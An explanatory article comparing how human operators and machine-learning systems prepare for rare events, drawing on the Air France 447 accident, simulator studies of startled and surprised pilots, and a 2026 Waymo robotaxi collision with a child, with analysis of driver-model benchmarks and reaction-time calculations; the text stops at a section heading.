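# How People and AI Systems Differ in Their Preparation for Rare Situations

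## How people and machines are prepared for rare events

A rare situation is an event so infrequent that an individual operator seldom or never encounters it, or a normal training set (the examples from which a machine learns) contains few or no instances of it. Pilots, drivers and plant operators spend nearly all their working time in ordinary conditions, but occasionally an engine stops, a child runs out between parked cars, or two instruments disagree. Computers that fly, steer or give advice also encounter rare situations. People and machines prepare for these events differently, and they fail in different ways when one occurs.

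Problems can be common even when each particular problem is rare. The Volpe Center, a research institute of the US Department of Transportation, found in data from normal flights that pilots regularly face systems that fail or behave unexpectedly. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman draws on some thirty years of work on self-driving cars to describe a similar pattern on roads, which he calls a "heavy tail" of events. Each event is so unlikely that the training data probably lack it, but there are so many that their combined risk is too large to ignore.

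### Three kinds of rare situation

Airline crews practise for engine failure, yet most pilots never have one in their careers, according to the engineering consultancy Exponent. A retired TWA pilot, writing for the pilots' association AOPA, counted 53,322 jet-engine hours without a failure (each hour in a three-engined aircraft counts as three) and noted that airline pilots train for engine failure more than for any other emergency. Although individual pilots rarely face one, the industry has seen enough failures to write a standard response and train every pilot in it.

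Many other situations are known but go unpractised because simulator time is limited. *Turbofan Engine Malfunction Recognition and Response* (2009), a working group's report for the US aviation regulator, the FAA, lists 49 combinations of engine malfunction and phase of flight. Seven conditions accounted for 54 of the 79 accidents and incidents in an industry database. The group gave those seven priority in the simulator and used video and written material to cover a wider range. It also found that how often crews practised a malfunction did not match how often it occurred. One of the most drilled malfunctions, an engine failure at the speed where a crew must commit to taking off, almost never occurs in service. There is still reason to drill it, because a sudden and complete loss of thrust is probably the hardest failure to handle.

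*Human capability to cope with unexpected events* (2017), a report for the Swedish nuclear regulator SSM, describes a similar classification by the sociologist Ron Westrum. Regular threats occur often enough for a standard response. Irregular threats, such as the accident aboard Apollo 13, are too numerous and varied for anyone to prepare for them all, so people must improvise. Unexampled events, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, lie outside the responders' collective experience and force them to rethink what is happening.

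Whether an event counts as unforeseen depends largely on who is asked. Hollnagel (2008), in *From regular threats to unexampled events*, recalls that the US Secretary of Homeland Security described Hurricane Katrina in 2005 as a combination of catastrophes that exceeded the planners' foresight. Three years earlier, a New Orleans newspaper had run a five-part series predicting such a storm. Rarity is also distinct from surprise. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, classify events separately by severity, frequency and expectedness, so a common event can still catch a crew unprepared, while the crew may have warning of a novel one.

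### What people bring

People prepare for rare events mostly through ordinary work. According to SSM, skilled operators recognise a situation as typical, act on what usually follows, and use the attention they save to look further ahead. The best drivers seldom need their superior car control because they avoid situations that would require it. Relying on expectation helps operators handle familiar disturbances, but an event outside their expectations can absorb so much attention that their other tasks suffer too, and they may lose control quickly.

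*Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, a set of NASA slides by Burian, Barshi and Dismukes (2003), reports that pilots practice emergency procedures twice a year or less. The practice sessions are also simpler than real emergencies. *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Burian, Barshi and Dismukes, 2005) reports that instructors often reset the simulator before the crew has finished dealing with a problem, and that the checklist normally works. *Are Airlines Training Pilots for the Real World?*, an article in *Flying*, likewise reports that airlines usually train pilots on one emergency at a time.

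Checklists cover some of what the drills leave out, if the crew has time to read them. In April 1988 an 18-foot section of fuselage tore away from a Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet. The crew estimated that in the 13 minutes before landing they completed all or large parts of 17 checklists, mostly from memory. One of them told Burian and colleagues that she had been able to consult the emergency checklists only twice, the second time after landing.

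Airline crews can also call on controllers, cabin staff and dispatchers for help. Airlines give everyone common roles and procedures, so that strangers can work as a team at once. Cruit, Kochan and colleagues (2022), in *Air Carrier Training Recommendations to Address Limitations of Pilot Procedures*, interviewed 50 airline pilots about unexpected events. The pilots said that when no procedure fitted, they adapted a known one and drew on their knowledge of the aircraft and their experience of similar problems. They were describing their own habits, and the researchers did not measure how well they flew. Ordinary motorists have everyday driving experience but very little of the other preparation that airline crews have.

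Burian and colleagues reviewed 107 reports of emergencies and abnormal situations from a US safety database. Nineteen of the 22 "textbook" cases, which were generally single failures with good checklists and plenty of simulator practice behind them, were handled well, compared with 6 of the other 85. These figures are a poor guide to how often crews fail, because people choose whether to file such reports and the researchers also counted defective checklists and other materials as bad handling. Few emergencies in the air end in an accident.

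People who have practised for an emergency can also be poorly prepared for it when it looks different from the training. Steve Casner of NASA and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams gave 18 active Boeing 747 pilots a series of emergencies in a simulator. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies came as they did in training. When the same emergencies came in an unfamiliar form, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors, according to the press release *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015).

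### What machines bring

A learning machine starts from recorded examples. For a driverless car, these are camera images, other sensor readings and drivers' actions, and for a general-purpose AI model, they are largely text and pictures. Training adjusts the machine's parameters, the numbers that determine its output for a given input, until the outputs match the examples or score well on some measure. Developers also use simulation to train machines on collisions that are too dangerous or too rare to record on a road. No simulator matches the world exactly, and researchers have studied some aspects of the match more than others. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, counts 107 studies that compare sensing or perception and 34 that compare safety events or outcomes.

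The developer of an AI system typically fixes its parameters before release and installs the same ones in every unit. A self-driving car that narrowly avoids a crash therefore drives no differently afterward unless the company retrains the system and sends out a new version, which changes every car at once. A new car has the results of all the fleet's training from its first trip, whereas a new pilot doesn't start with a colleague's twenty years of flying experience.

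Engineers usually put fallback rules around the learned part of a system, such as slowing down, stopping, or handing control to a person. They write these rules in advance, so a rule can misfire in circumstances they did not foresee. This problem also occurs in systems without machine learning. In the 1991 accident at Gottröra, Sweden, an MD-81 airliner took ice into its engines during take-off, and the damaged engines began to surge, meaning that the airflow through them kept breaking down. An automatic function for restoring thrust then raised the engine power, which made the surging worse and contributed to the failure of both engines. Burian and colleagues report that neither the pilots nor the airline had known the function existed.

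Driverless taxis also have human backup from remote assistance staff, who answer a vehicle's requests for guidance without driving it. Koopman regards today's services as a hybrid of computer and human driver, and argues that outside tightly constrained conditions they are not yet viable without these staff.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those in which it is used. Koopman's example is a car whose developers collected driving data only on sunny days. Rain changes both the camera images and the way the car responds to its controls, so what the system learned on sunny days may work poorly in rain. If the developers add data from wet days, a damp road still falls between the two groups of examples, and the system may treat it as wholly dry or wholly wet. A frozen road is far outside both groups, and the training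 gives the system no basis for a response.

More data will fix a dataset that lacks rain. It helps less with events that are part of normal driving but too rare to appear in any sample of practical size, just as the records of a million lottery tickets will probably not include a grand prize. New combinations of familiar things are also difficult. For example, the same sign, pole and person can call for different responses depending on how they are combined. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the car should stop and then drive on. If the person is a road worker holding the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it round.

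Situations that are common for people may be rare for a machine. Koopman's team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. He therefore defines an edge case, the industry's term for a rare or unusual situation, as anything under-represented in the training data. This definition is a useful correction to companies that excuse an embarrassing failure as a freak event. But he also holds that every mistake without an equipment defect is by definition an edge case, which makes it impossible to test the claim that machines fail on what they have not been trained for.

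Testing the claim requires choosing the unfamiliar cases beforehand. *BLUE* (2026), a paper on a driving model that uses vision and language, describes a benchmark that does this, Fail2Drive, which has 100 standard routes and 100 rare and difficult ones in a driving simulator. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) reports that another driving model, SimLingo, succeeded on 79.3 per cent of the standard routes and 55.0 per cent of the rare and difficult ones, a relative drop of roughly 30 per cent. This result covers one model in one simulator, and an average over routes cannot show whether performance declined somewhat or collapsed on any of them.

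### Six claimed differences

Arguments about whether people or machines cope better with rare events usually rest on the same six points. Startle, a fast and involuntary bodily reaction to a sudden, intense or threatening stimulus, can disrupt a person but does not occur in computers. Human skills decay without use, while a machine's stored parameters do not. A machine can practise an emergency millions of times, while a pilot can practise it only a few times. People have world understanding, which is general knowledge of how objects, people and institutions behave, and they can use it in situations they have never practised. Koopman credits drivers with this understanding and with sensing that something is wrong well enough to reduce the risk and gain time. Critics of machines also argue that machines fail abruptly, while people get worse gradually. Because every unit of a machine has the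 same parameters, one flaw can make many units fail together, which is called a common-cause failure.

Abrupt failure may not distinguish machines from people. Hancock and colleagues adopt the engineer David Woods's definition of brittleness, a rapid drop in performance once events push a system past the limits of what it can handle. Machines are usually the ones criticized for this, but SSM describes human control in nearly the same terms. It compares a person to a juggler who keeps many plates spinning with little effort until one wobbles, and who may lose the others in trying to save it. If both people and machines fail this way, the difference may lie in where their limits are.

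Some differences between people and AI systems may not clearly favor either. When all the machines in a fleet have identical parameters, they share any flaw, but a repair can also be applied to all of them. Stress narrows a pilot's attention and reduces working memory, but it affects well-learned motor skills much less, as Burian and colleagues note, so it should impair diagnosing a problem more than flying by hand.

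Accident records are a lopsided source for comparing how well people and machines handle rare events. They cover crashes, but may leave out the trouble a pilot quietly heads off or the collision a car avoids by braking in time. Hancock and colleagues contrast two approaches to safety. In Safety-I, investigators study failures and tend to respond to each human error with more automation, which has made flying safer over the years. Proponents of Safety-II study why operations usually succeed, and give much of the credit to human improvisation.

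### Who is compared with whom

The answers also depend on which human drivers are used for comparison. The average driver's record includes hours spent tired, distracted or drunk, which gives an easy advantage to a machine that monitors the road constantly. An attentive driver is a harder standard, which engineers have tried to define as the "careful and competent driver", a model for judging automated vehicles. *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) objects that such models are sets of rules for encounters among only one to three road users, and proposes a baseline drawn from large-scale recordings of real driving. That baseline would be more realistic, but ordinary driving includes few emergencies, so it would probably have the least data on rare events.

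A trained airline crew is a different human benchmark from a lone driver because it has two pilots, recurrent drills, checklists and a controller on the radio. Findings about startled motorists may not apply to such a crew, and a crew's rescue of a crippled airliner is weak evidence of how a lone driver would handle an emergency on a motorway.

The choice of machine matters as much. A narrow controller, built for one task such as keeping a car in its lane, has only what its designers and training data supplied for that task. A general-purpose model has learned from material on many subjects and might use some of it in an event it wasn't trained for, though it would have to do so reliably and in time. Koopman's conclusion that machine learning has no common sense comes from driverless cars, and it may apply better to narrow controllers than to general-purpose models. The fair comparison for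 a robotaxi that can call remote staff is a person who can also ask for help.

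## Air France 447 and experiments on surprised pilots

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled at high altitude and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. France's civil aviation investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from its two recorders in *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The automation had disconnected when the rare situation began, leaving the pilots to fly by hand, and they lost control of an aircraft that could still fly.

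### The flight

The captain had gone to rest about eight minutes earlier, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The one flying was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours. His colleague in the left seat was 37 and had 6,547. They were cruising at 35,000 feet, at night, in light turbulence. At 2:10:05 the airspeed readings went wrong, probably because ice crystals had blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes used to measure airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot disconnected, then the automatic thrust control. The flight computers also switched to a mode called alternate law, which lacks the protections that normally keep a pilot from pulling the aircraft into a stall.

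In every earlier incident of this kind that BEA analysed, the autopilot had also disconnected and left the flying to the crew. It is designed to do so because an autopilot that acts on false speeds could endanger the aircraft. But on Flight 447, the disconnection gave two pilots manual control without notice, in an unfamiliar mode, at an altitude where airline pilots did not fly by hand. Pilots can lose manual skill through lack of use, but these two had hardly any practice at that altitude in the first place.

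The copilot in the right-hand seat announced that he had the controls. The aircraft had begun to roll to the right, and he countered by moving the stick sideways, nearly from stop to stop. He also pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, losing speed. His colleague noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop the climb.

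Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle of attack (the angle at which it meets the air) is too steep. The remedy is to lower the nose, but the pilot set full thrust and kept pulling back on the stick. About fifteen seconds later, all three speed displays agreed again, so the original fault had gone, but the aircraft was near its peak of 38,000 feet and losing the speed it needed to stay there.

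When the captain came back, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet a minute. Its engines were near full power and its nose was above the horizon, as in a climb, but its angle of attack exceeded 40 degrees. The copilots told him they had lost control and did not understand why. None of the three ever mentioned a stall. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection.

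### Why the pilot kept pulling

BEA attributes how hard the pilot first pulled back on the stick to startle and emotional shock, made worse by the lack of high-altitude practice and the unfamiliar control mode. He may also have been trying to correct a drop of about 300 feet that his altitude display showed because of false air data. BEA considers it normal for any crew to be surprised at that moment.

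The investigators found it much harder to explain why he went on pulling. They ruled out a badly adjusted seat with reasonable certainty. The roll or the stream of failure messages may have taken up his attention, or he may have been acting, half deliberately, on a wish to climb that he had voiced before the emergency. He may also have had no mental capacity left to make sense of what was happening. The investigators could not tell from the recordings which of these it was.

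There is better evidence that he thought the aircraft was flying too fast. Air noise and the shaking that comes with a stall can suggest excessive speed, and the warning screen showed a maximum speed but no minimum. Fifty-one seconds after the continuous stall warning began, he said he had the impression that they were going fast, then moved the thrust levers to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. But he had earlier set full thrust, which is a response to a stall. BEA concludes that he mixed responses to two opposite problems, stalling and flying too fast.

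A display called the flight director may have added to the confusion. Its green crossbars show a pilot where to point the nose. They disappeared when the airspeed readings became unreliable and returned four seconds before the continuous stall warning began, in a mode set for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. A pilot who followed them would have had reason to distrust the warning.

All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed readings in a simulator, the pilot at the controls only four months before. But the exercise took place shortly after take-off, with the flight controls in their normal mode and no alarm sounding. Over the Atlantic, the same fault produced a string of messages, none of which identified the fault. The copilots had met stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, flown at about 10,000 feet, in which they expected the warning and had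 prepared their response. In cruise, the normal angle of attack is much closer to the one that sets off the warning.

According to the BEA, the pilot may have remembered a nose-up angle of 12.5 degrees from the stall-warning procedure for take-off and kept to that angle at 38,000 feet. If so, he was using a learned response outside the conditions for which it was correct, as an AI system does under distribution shift.

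Other crews had misread similar events. Air France crews filed nine reports of unreliable speeds in cruise between May 2008 and March 2009, seven of which mentioned a stall warning, and the airline later found six more cases in its flight data. In the wider set of incidents that BEA studied, nearly all the crews who heard the stall warning thought it irrelevant, and none appears to have carried out the memorised emergency manoeuvre for doubtful speeds. Those crews survived even if they misunderstood the situation, because a brief loss of speed readings is not dangerous in itself if speed, pitch and thrust stay about the same. Flight 447 differed from these incidents in its sustained climb.

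Having a second pilot, one of the advantages of an airline crew over a lone driver, helped less than it might have. Each pilot has his own sidestick and cannot easily see how the other is moving his. The copilot in the left seat saw the climb on the instruments and called for a descent, but once the nose came down a little, he went back to looking for the failure and then called the captain.

### Startle, surprise and changing one's frame

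Startle and surprise often occur together, and pilots use the words loosely. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, separate them because they impair performance in different ways. Startle sharply raises stress, which can disrupt thinking and fine motor control. Surprise is a mismatch between what people expected and what they perceive, which they have to resolve before they can choose the right action. A loud bang can startle someone who was expecting it, and a slow fuel leak can surprise a crew without startling them. People can also be surprised when something they expected doesn't happen.

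The startle reflex begins within about a tenth of a second. It includes a blink, raised shoulders, bent elbows and closing fingers, according to *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026). None of these movements helps someone holding a control stick. *Startle Effect Management*, a study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) for EASA, the European aviation regulator, reports that the reflex itself lasts no more than about 1.5 seconds. It can disrupt a simple task for up to three seconds and a complex movement for up to ten.

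NLR explains the reaction by describing two routes that a signal takes through the brain. A fast route carries a crude version of the signal to the amygdala, which sets off the body's response to danger. A slower route goes through the cortex, which analyses the signal in more detail and can stop the response. If the situation stays unclear, the cortex has no basis for stopping the response, and the stress persists.

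Surprise takes longer to resolve because the person may have to change their frame, the interpretation that guides what they attend to and do. Landman and colleagues describe a frame as a set of connected knowledge and procedures that lets a person make sense of new information and readily think of the appropriate actions. When information does not fit the frame, the person may have to find another, which takes conscious reasoning. The pilot of flight 447 apparently read the noise and shaking as signs of excessive speed. He would have had to recognise them as signs of a stall before lowering the nose seemed the obvious thing to do.

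Stress impairs this kind of reasoning, so startle can make a surprise harder to resolve. A person may stay confused, lose track of the situation, or adopt a new frame that is also wrong.

NLR assumes that lasting stress of this kind affected the crew of flight 447, and that the pilot may have pulled on the stick without knowing it. The recordings neither confirm nor exclude this. The reflex alone is too brief to explain the accident, because the pilot kept pulling while the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Lasting stress, a wrong frame, or both would fit the timing better.

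Most surprises in the cockpit do no harm. NLR cites a review of aviation reports by Kochan, Breiter and Jentsch, in which an unexpected event made matters worse in 72.4 per cent of the accidents and 70.5 per cent of the flights that otherwise went normally. These figures are so close that the review does little to explain what turns a surprise into an accident, although NLR takes the first as a sign that surprise is linked to the severity of the outcome. Finding out what makes the difference requires an experiment in which the same event happens with and without warning.

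### The same stall, expected and unexpected

Landman and colleagues ran such an experiment in a moving simulator in the Netherlands with 20 airline pilots, who averaged almost 7,000 flying hours. The pilots had a 20-minute briefing on stall recovery and then practised eight recoveries, four of them from stalls. Each pilot later faced another stall scenario twice, once expecting it and once not. Half the pilots had the expected stall first.

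The researchers caused both stalls in the same way. A strong tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds, while the simulator secretly adjusted the trim to push the nose up. In the expected condition, the pilots knew they would stall on crossing a landmark. In the other condition, they believed the stall exercises were over and a new part of the experiment about illusions of movement had begun. The researchers asked them to climb over a landmark and pay attention to how the climb felt. Just before the landmark, as the stall began, the researchers asked the pilots to rate themselves on a motion-sickness scale posted low on the right side of the cockpit, which drew their eyes away from the instruments.

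The pilots took an average of 2.02 seconds to respond to the expected stall and 4.12 seconds to respond to the unexpected one. They also followed the recovery procedure less closely:

| Step in the recovery | Pilots who met it, stall expected | Pilots who met it, stall unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected automatic thrust early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began with nose-down control | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
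| Lowered the nose enough, without provoking a further stall warning | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used nose-down trim | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

No pilot did better on these measures when surprised. Six did equally well, six missed one more step, three missed two more, and five missed three more. One pilot said afterwards that he had pictured the coming task differently and had to switch, which is close to a description of reframing.

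To be counted among the 16 pilots or the six, a pilot had to begin with nose-down control and make no strong roll or rudder input within two seconds of it. The drop therefore does not mean that ten more pilots forgot to push the nose down. One pilot in the surprise condition pushed the nose fully down but failed because he also applied full control against a dropping wing, which he should have done later. Dealing with the roll too early is still a fault, and the pilot of flight 447 also became absorbed in keeping his wings level.

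Some of the extra 2.1 seconds probably came from the distraction, because a pilot who is looking at a sickness scale will notice a stall later even if it doesn't surprise him. The pilots also had little training. Even when they expected the stall, only about half met three of the four criteria, and Landman and colleagues acknowledge that fully proficient pilots might resist the effect. All the pilots recovered, and none came near a critical safety limit. They lost an average of 1,693 feet when surprised and 1,508 feet when they expected the stall.

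The experiment also doesn't show that surprise caused the whole effect. On a scale from 0 to 10, the pilots' ratings of surprise rose from 1.4 to 8.4 when the stall was unexpected, but their ratings of startle also rose, from 1.2 to 4.3. Their heart rates went up by about 14 beats a minute in both conditions, and the difference in reported anxiety was too small to be reliable. This suggests that expectation mattered more than fear, at least in a simulator, where the pilots were in no danger.

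In 2013, Casner, Geven and Williams found a similar gap between how 18 Boeing 747 pilots handled familiar and unfamiliar versions of the same emergencies. Landman and colleagues add that these pilots also responded more slowly to unexpected events, but that the researchers did not report checking whether the pilots had felt surprised. In both experiments, the pilots responded correctly when they recognised the situation, so a lack of skill probably does not explain much of the difference.

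### Separating startle from surprise

Chen and colleagues tried to measure the two effects separately. They put 26 professional pilots through eight short flights in a moving simulator of a light twin-engined aircraft. Six flights contained an event, such as an engine failure, a lightning strike, shifting cargo or a blank main display, and two contained nothing unusual. Each pilot flew alone while listening to a digit every 2.5 seconds, and clicked a button once if it was odd and twice if it was even. Slower clicking indicated that the pilot had less attention to spare. After each flight, the pilots rated their startle and surprise on questionnaires scored from 1 to 5.

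The researchers adjusted for differences between scenarios and between pilots, and found that pilots responded 49 milliseconds more slowly for each extra point on the startle rating. The estimate for surprise was two milliseconds per point, too small to distinguish from chance. Neither rating predicted how many digits the pilots got right.

The effect of startle is small, since going from the bottom of the scale to the top would add about a fifth of a second to reaction time. The task the pilots had to perform mattered more. The lightning strike was the most startling event on average, yet it slowed them no more than an ordinary take-off did. The engine failure, which they had to correct by hand, added almost half a second to their normal reaction time and cut their share of correct answers by 30 percentage points. The pilots soon returned to normal after the lightning and the blank display,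 but in the three scenarios that required manual correction they remained slower for all 28 seconds measured.

These results do not contradict the stall experiment, because clicking in response to digits is weak evidence of whether a pilot has understood an emergency. A pilot with the wrong frame might click as fast as one with the right frame. Chen and colleagues suggest that their events may have been too simple to require much reframing. An engine failure is demanding, but a professional pilot can recognize it. The study also relied on the pilots' own ratings, and a simulator probably startles people less than real danger does.

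Pilots with more flying hours slowed down less, with a correlation of about −0.6, but they were also older, so the difference could be due to either experience or age. NLR describes earlier work by Kochan in which flying expertise neither helped nor hindered pilots facing unexpected upsets, while general good judgement did help. Long experience may not protect a crew, since the captain of flight 447 had almost 11,000 hours.

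### Training people to handle surprise

Chen and colleagues conclude that pilots need training specifically for startle. NLR would focus mostly on surprise, which is more common in flight, and finds no evidence in accident data that startling events have worse consequences. They disagree partly about what to measure. A delay of a fifth of a second on a side task may matter when a pilot has to act at once, but the crew of flight 447 had 46 seconds before the continuous warning. That was enough time to recover from a reflex if they had used the time to work out what was wrong.

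NLR also argues against preparing crews for a fixed list of surprising events, because almost anything can surprise a crew at the wrong moment. It worked with the airline KLM to develop a short technique that pilots could use after any startling or surprising event. Forty KLM pilots volunteered for a training session that combined classroom teaching with simulator coaching and fitted into an airline's normal recurrent training.

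Pilots who used the technique did better on some of the behaviours that KLM assesses, such as collecting information after an unexpected event. Classroom teaching followed by simulator practice worked better than classroom teaching alone. The pilots rated the course highly and felt more capable afterwards, but their opinions are weaker evidence than their behaviour in the simulator. NLR says the pilots would need more repetition for the training to become more effective over time.

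The trial shows that an airline can teach such a technique in the time it has, but not that the technique would prevent an accident. The organisations that designed the technique also ran the trial, and pilots taking a course about surprise expect to be surprised. Collecting information also helps only if someone keeps the aircraft stable meanwhile, and the copilot in the left seat of flight 447 was collecting information for much of the time that the aircraft was climbing. Landman and colleagues favour less predictable training scenarios and later tested them.

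Pilots may also learn too little from the surprises they do have. NLR cites the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who found that people looking back judge unexpected events to have been less surprising than they were. Professionals may be especially prone to this if they feel that admitting surprise means admitting a mistake.

### What a machine is spared

A computer doesn't get startled or stressed, so it has an advantage in the first seconds of an emergency, especially when engineers have already worked out the right response, such as lowering the nose in a stall.

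Surprise is less clearly a human weakness. A machine also acts on an interpretation of its surroundings, and it can keep to a wrong one without being startled, as the automated test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 did. The A330's systems had a similar problem. The flight director displayed guidance for a climb as the aircraft was losing speed. The stall warning stopped when the measured speeds became invalid, although the aircraft was by then deep in a stall. When the pilot later did the right thing and pushed the nose down, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. BEA believes that these interruptions confused the captain. The rules for the warning apparently did not allow for an aircraft so far outside normal flight.

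The aircraft's computers had a monitor designed to detect blocked Pitot probes, and it reacted almost at once when several of the measured speeds suddenly fell. But it only changed the control mode, and the crew's screens showed the consequences without the cause, which the crew never fully worked out. The automation could not keep flying the aircraft without reliable speeds, although holding a suitable pitch and thrust for about a minute would probably have been enough.

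## A child runs into the road: machine reaction and human anticipation

Computers don't startle, which should matter most when a hazard appears a few metres ahead and the right response is simply to brake. On 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl ran in front of a driverless taxi near a school in Santa Monica, California. The car hit her, and she reported minor injuries. Waymo, the Alphabet-owned company that operates the taxi, says an attentive human driver would have hit her much harder. But a careful driver might have been going more slowly before she appeared, and federal investigators are looking into that.

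### The collision in Santa Monica

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the collision. At about 8:30 a.m., the taxi let out a passenger in front of the school, turned left and drove on with no one inside at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing for a stop sign in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the last one, went round its front and ran across the road from behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a tall SUV. The taxi braked but struck her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. A remote assistance worker in Michigan called emergency services and later directed the car to the side of the road.

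NHTSA (2026), the federal road-safety regulator, had earlier described the SUV as double-parked and noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The taxi was within the 25-mph speed limit, but a 15-mph zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier, a distance the car would cover in roughly a second and a half at 17 mph.

Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, braked hard and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. It adds that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph, so the benefit would be large if both figures are right.

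The NTSB confirms the initial speed and the braking, but it gives no impact speed and has not yet determined the cause. Waymo's claim about the human driver is hard to check from its statement, which leaves out how far away the girl was when she came into view and what reaction time the company assumed for the human. The NTSB has footage from the car and from a school camera, so it may be able to check the claim.

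### The attentive-driver model

Waymo calls its model of a human driver NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Its engineers put the modelled driver into a simulated emergency and compare the result with what the automated car does. They need to specify when the driver responds and how the driver brakes or steers.

To model the timing, Waymo's researchers used recordings of volunteers going about their ordinary driving in the United States. They sampled rear-end crashes and near-crashes and excluded drivers who were drowsy or had looked away, which left 36 events. On each video, they marked the first surprising sign of danger, such as a car braking on a clear road, and the moment when the danger was plain. The time between these two points is the ramp-up time. They then fitted a line to the drivers' responses:

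response time = 0.63 s + 0.47 × ramp-up time

If the danger is obvious at once, the modelled driver responds in 0.63 seconds, including the time to move a foot to the brake. If the danger takes two seconds to become obvious, the response takes about 1.6 seconds. Individual drivers' response times varied a good deal around this trend (the correlation was 0.55). The researchers also compared the model's predictions with average response times from four simulator studies.

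According to the survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), once the modelled driver responds, the braking force rises at a constant rate to a maximum. The driver can also swerve. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Kusano, Beatty and colleagues explain that Waymo simulates braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, then keeps the best of the three outcomes. A real driver has to choose without knowing how each would turn out. Kusano and colleagues also acknowledge that no real driver performs at NIEON's level, since everyone looks away from the road at times.

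Waymo uses NIEON, its driver model, as a pass mark for new software. Within each group of similar scenarios, the software must have no more collisions or serious injuries than NIEON. Kusano and colleagues report that Waymo gave the modelled driver a faster response when the other party was a pedestrian or cyclist, which made the test stricter. Waymo also set a lower threshold for counting a predicted injury to a child as serious.

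In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues applied the comparison to simulated conflicts based on real fatal crashes. In the 16 conflicts that the automated car entered, it removed 93 per cent of the risk of serious injury, compared with 84 per cent for NIEON. It did better than NIEON in every case. This is evidence that the car responds well to other people's dangerous mistakes, although 16 simulations are a small sample.

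Peer reviewers have examined the research, but Waymo has done most of the checking itself, and everyone who wrote these two papers worked for the company. The 36 events used to fit the response times were all rear-end conflicts between vehicles, which are a weak guide to how quickly a driver would respond to a child running out from behind an SUV.

Waymo developed a newer model, ReD (for Reference Driver), with Delft University of Technology, and outside researchers had a larger part in it. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The modelled driver predicts several possible futures, initially assuming that other drivers will obey the rules of the road. As events depart from what the driver expected and wanted, a measure of surprise builds up. When it reaches a threshold, the driver drops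 the current plan and looks for a better one. This resembles the change of frame that a surprised pilot has to make. The model slows this change to a human pace by limiting how many plans the driver can consider and how fast a foot can move between the pedals.

The researchers adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in two scenarios, a car braking ahead and an oncoming car swerving across. They then tested it with the same settings on a third scenario, in which a car fails to give way at a junction. None of the three involved a pedestrian. Waymo (2026) has released research code for non-commercial use, so other researchers can run their own tests.

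### A worked example of reaction and speed

A simple calculation shows how much a fraction of a second can matter. The numbers here are illustrative and are not measurements from Santa Monica. Suppose a child appears 5 metres ahead of a car that can brake at 7 m/s². The car keeps its speed *v* during the reaction time *t*, then brakes over whatever distance is left. If it cannot stop in time, the impact speed is:

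impact speed = √(*v*² − 2 × 7 × (5 − *vt*))

A child runs into the road 5 metres ahead of a car travelling at 17 mph, or 7.6 metres per second. If the car takes 0.2 seconds to react, it travels 1.5 metres before it starts braking. That leaves 3.5 metres for braking, and the car hits the child at about 7 mph. If it takes 0.5 seconds to react, it travels 3.8 metres first and has only 1.2 metres left for braking.

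| Speed when the child appears | Reaction time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 0.2 s | Impact at about 7 mph |
| 17 mph | 0.5 s | Impact at about 14 mph |
| 15 mph | 0.2 s | Stops about 0.4 m short |
| 15 mph | 0.5 s | Impact at about 10 mph |
| 10 mph | 0.5 s | Stops about 1.3 m short |

The results at 17 mph are close to Waymo's figures, so its claim is physically plausible, but they depend heavily on the assumed reaction time. If the driver took 0.63 seconds, NIEON's response time for a sudden hazard in a rear-end conflict, the impact speed would rise from about 14 mph to nearly 17, and the gap between human and machine would be wider than Waymo claims. A driver who was already expecting a child might respond sooner, which would narrow the gap.

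In this example, a slower approach helps more than a faster reaction. A person who has slowed to 10 mph stops in time, while the machine at 17 mph hits the child despite reacting more than twice as fast. The machine would also stop in time if it slowed to just 15 mph, the limit in the zone the taxi had just left, so a robotaxi that approached cautiously would have both advantages.

### Whether a careful driver would have slowed down

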